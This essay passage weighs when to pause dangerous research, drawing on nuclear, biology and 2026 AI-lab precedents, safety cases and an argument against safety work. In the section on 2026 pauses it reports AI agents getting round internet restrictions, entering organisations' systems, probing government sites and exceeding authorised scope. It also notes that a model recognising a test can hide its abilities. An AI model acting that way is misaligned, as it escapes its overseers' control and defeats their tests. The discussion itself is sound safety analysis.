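The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, long before anyone could have caused one, so people have had plenty of warning about what might happen, though they still know very little about how likely it is. Researchers in other fields have sometimes acted on warnings of that kind.

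### Five precedents

| Case | What people feared | Who decided | What stopped | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 1945 | The explosion would set fire to the atmosphere | Physicists and officials, in secret | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bacteria carrying dangerous genes would escape | The biologists doing the work | Certain experiments, for about seven months | Safety rules agreed at a conference |
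| Bird flu, 2012–13 | A virus that spreads between mammals would escape, or someone would copy it | 39 flu researchers | Work on making the virus spread more easily, for a year | The researchers, once some governments had set conditions |
| Enhanced viruses, 2014–17 | A laboratory accident would start a pandemic | The US government | New federal funding, for three years | A review before funding |
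| Mirror life, 2024 | Bacteria that immune systems can't recognise | 38 scientists, who could only advise | Some researchers' own plans to build it | Nothing, unless evidence shows that it would be safe |

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller completed the cautiously worded report LA-602 in August 1946, thirteen months after the nuclear test, but Häggström writes as though the physicists had it when they went ahead. They had earlier calculations, and according to Douglas, the physicist Hans Bethe had found ignition scientifically impossible.

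If a bomb heats air enough, nitrogen nuclei in it will fuse and release energy, but electrons will also radiate energy away. The report compares these two rates, because the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming far more reactions than were likely, and the losses still exceeded the gains. At the highest temperatures they considered, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, though no bomb then planned could have made enough air that hot.

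Not everyone on the project was as calm as Bethe. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Compton would have accepted a risk of up to about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that equals about 7,000 expected deaths. When the bomb went off, the light was so bright and lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

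Even Bridgman wanted more care the next time. In March 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode a bomb under water at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even a slight risk of igniting the ocean looked very weak to an outsider. His main worry was that the public would find out and turn against science. He was less troubled by the ocean exploding, which, as Jalloh quotes him, "would not very much affect a world of dead men". Someone forwarded his letter to the general in charge of the bomb programme, and the tests took place that July.

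Biologists did better in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The following February, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. For some experiments this meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

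Critics have complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments wrote the rules and left biological weapons off the agenda. The fears turned out to be largely exaggerated, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, because it delayed some biologists' work by only seven months, and the authorities could relax the rules partly because researchers had gained experience while following them.

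The flu researchers paused too late to prevent the experiments that had caused the alarm. In 2011 laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The pause began in January 2012 and was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and journals published both experiments during that time. The US government imposed the next pause after American laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That pause applied only to research funded by the US government. By early 2019, the review process that replaced it had approved further work at both original laboratories.

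The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the research. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought creating one was at least ten years away. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards that goal and stopped.

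The mirror-life researchers gave up little more than their own plans by stopping, because nobody had built anything and no industry was waiting for the work. The recombinant DNA researchers also had fairly little to lose, since biotechnology companies hardly existed yet. AI companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the work they would be stopping. By Collingridge's reasoning, pausing frontier AI research would probably have been easy some years ago, but, as Amodei says, there was less to learn from a pause then.

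### When the safety argument is wrong

A scientist who has calculated that an experiment is safe should also ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If A means that the argument for safety is sound and X means that the catastrophe happens, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

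Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. That is about a thousand times the argument's figure and ten times the ceiling that Price took from commercial aviation.

Nearly all of the total comes from the chance of a mistake. If the scientist refined her calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1 percent. She would do better to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the total would fall to about two in a billion. Physicists have tried to do this for particle accelerators. They point out that cosmic rays have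 been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years, which is reassuring even if some theory about the collisions is wrong.

Mistakes of this kind happen. In 1954 the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere tested a hydrogen bomb it expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

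The least reliable number in the formula is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flaw doesn't make catastrophe likely. If LA-602 had contained an error, the atmosphere would still almost certainly not have burned, because the error might have been harmless or might have exaggerated the danger. Setting this number high enough can make any experiment look reckless, but scientists can't honestly set it at zero. For advanced AI, where researchers disagree about the most basic facts, it would be very optimistic to assume that an argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed.

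### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Reuters reported that in early August the company paused any internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

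Anthropic halted its external evaluations of hacking ability after its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the agent that got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved the October release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

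By December, the August pauses were long over. OpenAI had given a condition for ending its September pause but had not set a date. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced at the end of November, could not end before January.

These pauses were real sacrifices for companies in a race. But they were closer to the flu researchers' pause than to Asilomar, because each followed an accident and covered only one company's work. OpenAI also judges for itself when it has met the condition it gave in September. The biologists at Asilomar judged their own work too, but they did so in front of journalists and published rules that other laboratories could follow.

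In September OpenAI also called for safety cases before training frontier models. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to produce them since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to show that it has found the dangers and dealt with them, not just that it has followed a list of rules.

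Asking for the case before training rather than before release makes sense after a summer in which the accidents happened during research. But the case is harder to make before training because the system doesn't exist yet, so the company has to argue from smaller models and from the strength of the barriers around the new one.

Häggström doubts that present tests could support such an argument. No finite number of tests covers everything a model may meet in use. A model that recognises a test can also hide its abilities, so the results are trustworthy only if we already know that the model can't or won't deceive us. He calls this circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, since a test can still catch a dangerous model, but he is right that passing a test proves much less than failing one. He also compares LA-602 with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report said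 that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI released it even though the report also said that further research was needed.

A safety case can also make the people who write it complacent. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

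Ord and his colleagues' formula shows how much a risk estimate depends on the soundness of the argument behind it. Suppose a company puts the risk from a training run at one in a million, but outside reviewers think there is a one in ten chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 percent risk if it is. The total risk is then about one in a thousand. The company could spend another year refining its estimate without changing that total, but a reviewer could change it much faster by finding the flaw or ruling it out.

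### The argument against safety work

All of this assumes that safety work makes people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer an argument that it may do the opposite. Suppose you are watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls and will die instead of breaking an ankle, so you should not give it to her.

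They think AI may be in the same position:

1. A safety failure will occur at some point. (They count an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

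We should therefore not provide the safety measures. People who hold this view don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to a more dangerous scalpel.

The third premise is quite realistic for some safety work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make such systems safer. The same approach later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT, which brought in money to build more powerful models.

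An optimist will reject the first premise. Suppose the chance of a disaster this year is 10 percent. If safety research halves that chance every year, the chance of ever having a disaster is only about 19 percent. If the yearly chance falls by 5 percent a year instead, the chance of ever having one is about 87 percent. If the yearly chance never falls below 1 percent, a disaster is bound to happen eventually.

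Cappelen and colleagues expect something like the last case. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as the programmers who write them and the regulators who enforce them. Safety is also harder to achieve than damage because it needs precision. Even if some AI systems helped to protect us from others, the balance between them would fluctuate. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but the first time he falls behind there will be a disaster, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

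These are good reasons to doubt that safety research will keep halving the risk. But they make failure certain only if people keep building more powerful systems forever, and one purpose of safety research is to find out when to stop. If a company abandons a model because of a test result, the test hasn't helped anyone build a more powerful system.

Others accept that failure is coming and would try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that measures to limit damage have the same weaknesses as those meant to prevent failure, and that a company that has them may advance faster. They make an exception for measures that do both, like handles fixed to a rock face, which help a climber avoid falling and can be grabbed during a fall. The ability to shut a model down and withdraw it from every customer might be such a measure.

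The second premise has another problem. The climber's small fall helps her because it ends the climb. An early AI disaster would not end AI research by itself, and if research continued, we would suffer the small disaster and then the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Nobody would allow the attack on the village just to make the first attack smaller. They reply that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself.

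That may be true, but it changes what the person who withholds safety is doing. If the early disaster helps only by frightening people into stopping, she is relying on thousands of deaths to produce the fear. This makes her uncomfortably similar to the terror bomber. Although she had never intended any harm, she would now need some to happen for her plan to work.

The argument is much stronger against one kind of safety work than against all of it. It is also a reason to stop advancing AI, since anyone with the power to withhold safety measures from an industry could probably use that power to slow the industry down. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

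### What the engineer can do

The engineer has five main options, and she can combine most of them.

On Douglas's view, it is often acceptable for her to continue, but only if she keeps asking what her work might do, including what happens if it goes wrong. If she has measured how much the assistant speeds up AI research, she should check the figure again after three months. Joy continued on roughly these terms, thinking he might one day have to stop.

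The engineer can redirect her work. Adamala stayed in biology and gave up only the mirror cells. Other researchers still make mirror molecules for drugs, which the 38 scientists did not ask them to stop doing. The engineer could ask to work on finding security holes in the barriers that keep AI agents inside their tests. Before she does, she should ask whether stronger barriers might also make the company willing to test something more dangerous behind them.

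She can set stop conditions. A useful one specifies what she will measure, what result will trigger it, who will decide and what will happen then. For example, the company might agree to suspend sales to AI laboratories if the assistant shortens their experiments by more than 20 percent, and to resume only after someone outside the sales department has reviewed the effect. It should agree to this before the release, because afterwards it will have a contract to lose and will be more inclined to treat a 20 percent effect as small.

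The engineer can speak out, first to her manager and then, if nothing happens, to the company's board, a regulator or the public. Bridgman's letter apparently changed little, but Berg's colleagues changed what he did by asking him an awkward question before he started. The engineer is well placed to ask such a question, but she has more to lose than Bridgman had and may have signed an agreement that limits what she can reveal.

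She can also refuse. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left, about seven months before the first test. Nearly all of his colleagues had the same information and stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, and others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Rotblat could leave when he did because he had a clear reason for being there and noticed when it no longer applied. The engineer would need to be just as clear about her own reason for staying.
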